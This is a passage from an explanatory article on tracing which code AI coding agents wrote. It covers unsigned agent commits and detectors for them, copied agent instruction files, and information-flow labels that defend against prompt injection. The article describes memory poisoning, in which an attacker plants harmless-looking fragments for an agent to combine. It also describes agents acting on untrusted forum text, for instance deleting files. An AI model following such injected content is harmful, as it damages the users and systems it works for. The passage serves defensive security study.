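Attribution trailers are also easy to leave out. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users or administrators turn its trailer off. Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three releases in a row. A missing trailer may therefore result from a software update rather than anyone's decision to hide something.

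Undisclosed use is common enough to matter. About 8% of the infrastructure pull requests that Barrak and colleagues studied had agent traces only in their commits. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled human in a dataset researchers often use mention an agent's help. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) searched 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found no agent trailers, only mentions of AI in ordinary prose. Some of the students took the course before coding agents were widespread, so the lack of trailers may partly reflect copying from chatbots.

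Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines of code, and the commits carried no agent signature. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their votes aren't evidence of who wrote the code.

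### Detecting agents that leave no signature

Horikawa and colleagues removed these signs and tested whether a program could still identify agents' commits. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, including commits by five agents, and tested detectors on repositories not used in training. The best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time.

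That sounds useful, but agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At this share, at most 33.2% of the commits that a detector flagged had an agent label. An invented detector shows why. Suppose it catches 80% of agents' commits and wrongly flags 10% of people's:

| In 1,000 commits | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 by agents | 400 | 50 | 89% |
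| 59 by agents | 47 | 94 | 33% |

The detector is the same in both rows. Other results in this field come from easier tests. *AgenTag* reports an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.85 from pull request text alone, but half of its test set came from agents. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2%, but for telling five known agents apart.

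In Horikawa and colleagues' study, most of the signal for detecting agents' commits came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. A new default message style could remove much of this difference. Detection of Copilot's commits fell sharply over ten months, as fewer of them used its standard template. One detector not trained on Claude Code's commits did barely better than chance on them.

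Some of the false alarms may be unsigned agent commits, because the study labelled a commit human if it found no sign of an agent. Even so, a detector of this quality can only suggest which commits to look at first. Horikawa and colleagues therefore ask the companies that make agents to record attribution when the agent commits.

A digital signature on the commit would make that record harder to forge, but it only identifies the key used, and an agent that works with a developer's full permissions may sign with the developer's key. Giving each agent its own account and key would avoid this, as long as the agent can't also use the developer's. The record could be kept under SLSA's source levels, because they require the hosting service to tie changes to authenticated accounts. Each service chooses the format of the detailed attestations.

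A single label can't show who wrote each line of a file. In a study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, people or agents made further changes to 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests, either before or after merging. A developer can also copy text from an agent's window into a file and commit it, and no account or key would show that the text came from an agent.

### Instruction files with no recorded origin

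Authorship also matters for instruction files such as AGENTS.md, because later agents follow them. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. With forks excluded, 10.1% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and three quarters of the matching pairs belonged to different organisations. The files had no record of which version was the original or whether anyone had approved it.

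A shared instruction can be useful, and copying one isn't a sign of danger. But if someone finds a harmful line in one copy, there is no list for warning the other projects. Madatha proposes managing these files like software packages, with digests, lockfiles and a log that reveals later edits. In tests, the prototype detected deliberate violations of its rules, but the tests did not measure whether it helps developers. A digest also could not be used to trace a file after even one edit.

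### What the agent had read

The shop's cart script also depends on the forum page that the agent adapted. Information-flow control is a method for tracking such influence. A program labels each piece of data, for instance as trusted or untrusted, and updates the labels as the data moves. The usual rule for trust is that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

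If the developer's request gets a 1 and the forum page gets a 0, the script gets a 0. A rule could then stop the agent from using the script in a sensitive action until a person has checked it.

It is hard to record where a file came from when a model wrote it. When an ordinary program copies a value from one variable to another, a tracker can follow each step. A model takes in the request, the repository and the forum page as one stream of text and writes something new, so nobody can easily tell which words in the script came from which source.

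CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, avoids part of the problem by using two separate models. One turns the user's request into a short program without reading untrusted data, and the other reads that data but cannot call tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. FIDES, from Microsoft researchers in the same year, also attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts.

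*SPA* (2026) applies a similar separation to agents that keep working across several requests. Whatever the model without tools writes gets the combined label of everything it received, so rewriting a web page can't make its content trusted. An action also gets the label of any text that determined whether the agent took it. If the agent deletes a file because of text from a forum, the deletion gets the forum's label even if the user supplied the file's name.

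These rules can label too much as untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to label an agent's memory. Giving everything from a session the label of its worst input misses nothing, but a single web excerpt makes the whole session untrusted. Labelling each item separately is more practical, but the system may misjudge which sources contributed to an item, especially if an attacker has written text to confuse it. *AgentKernel* labels items separately despite that risk and relies on separate limits on what the agent can run.

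Coding agents constantly read documentation, package descriptions and error messages from outside sources, so the strict rule would label nearly every file they write as untrusted. The label would then no longer help a reviewer choose which files to read. Information-flow control addresses this with endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A code review could serve as the endorsement, but a careless approval would remove the label from a file that should have kept it.

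### Labels after the session ends

A label is useful against deferred harm only if it still exists when the file runs. Ordinary files don't preserve it. Git stores a file's contents, its history and the commit message, but not a list of what the agent had read. When the pipeline or a later agent opens the cart script, nothing shows its connection to the forum page unless another system saved that information.

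*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) identifies this gap in agents' long-term memory. It describes FIDES as checking labels while the agent plans, but not preserving them when a model rewrites material and saves the result. A signature on the saved entry doesn't help, because the agent did write it. An attacker can plant harmless-looking pieces on several pages and wait for the agent to combine them in its own notes.

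Their system signs each memory entry and also records which earlier entries influenced it, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each link. If every link back to an outside source is above a threshold, the new entry is untrusted, and the system blocks sensitive actions that rely on it. The threshold is hard to set. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each further rewriting reduces it by 30%:

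| Rewriting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, a note keeps its untrusted label through four rewritings and loses it at the fifth. A threshold of 0.1 would preserve the label at the fifth rewriting, but would also label more harmless notes as untrusted.

In Ouyang and Hou's main test, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, while the full system stopped all three. That test used fixed attacks and no live model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed. They also ran six banking tasks with a real model. When they made the setup deliberately vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none did with the system. In the ordinary setup, only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence.

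Other designs also preserve labels between sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) saves them alongside the agent's memory and restores them with it. In one example, this happens three days after the agent stored a confidential forecast. *PerMIT* (2026) fixes a label on each block of memory when the agent writes it. The model that plans actions receives only a reference to an untrusted block, not its text. Someone or something has to confirm the content and create a new block before it is trusted, so the protection depends on that decision.

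Labels can therefore survive in a memory store built to keep them. But Terraform, git and a server's scheduler don't read an agent's memory store. To protect the online shop, the agent's runtime would have to attach the label to the commit, for example in an attestation, and the pipeline would have to check that label before running the script. The label would also have to survive edits by people and other agents who don't use the same system.

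### Origin and safety

A file with a well-documented origin can still cause harm. Google's operators followed their control procedures when they left UniSuper's field blank. The kitchen supplier's agent worked only from an employee's request and the company's own repository, which would both have been labeled as trusted, and it still wrote the line that exposed customers' bank details.

A provenance record can still help a team decide how closely to review a file. For example, a team could require a second reviewer when an agent has changed a workflow after reading outside text. But developers can often switch off the labels. Maintainers already merge pull requests from disclosed agents less often than those from people, and an extra review would give developers another reason not to disclose. Teams would do better to base the minimum review on what a file can do, whoever wrote it, and to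 use labels only to add checks, never treating a missing label as a reason to relax the review.

The case for recording provenance is stronger after an incident. If the shop discovers that the forum's example deletes paid orders, a record of inputs would let it list every script that an agent wrote after reading that page. Searching for the example's text could miss some of these scripts, because a model may have rewritten it completely. If the agent had instead misunderstood the request, a record of authorship would let the shop find other files from the same session.

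A quick inventory helps maintainers identify the affected files, but they still have to get those files removed. About an hour after TanStack's maintainers began responding, a scan of all 295 TanStack packages had identified the 42 that were affected. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the bad versions because npm doesn't let a maintainer remove a package that others depend on. They marked the versions as unsafe and had to wait for npm's staff to remove the files.

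Removing a package doesn't recover the passwords it has stolen. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims. Outside investigators began searching its logs on June 1, three weeks after the attack, and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users. They needed the logs because the packages' provenance could not have shown what happened inside the company. The same month, GitHub gave users a way to revoke their own exposed credentials during an incident.

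Agents' memories can be harder to clean than a package registry. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that current defences typically check a memory entry when an agent writes it but not again later. If the agent has already passed the entry to other agents, deleting the original leaves their copies in place.

The easiest useful record to add would be a session identifier that the agent's runtime includes in each commit. With it, an investigator could go from a failed pipeline run to the commit, and from there to the transcript of the session in which the agent wrote the file. The identifier wouldn't show what influenced each line, and someone could remove it.
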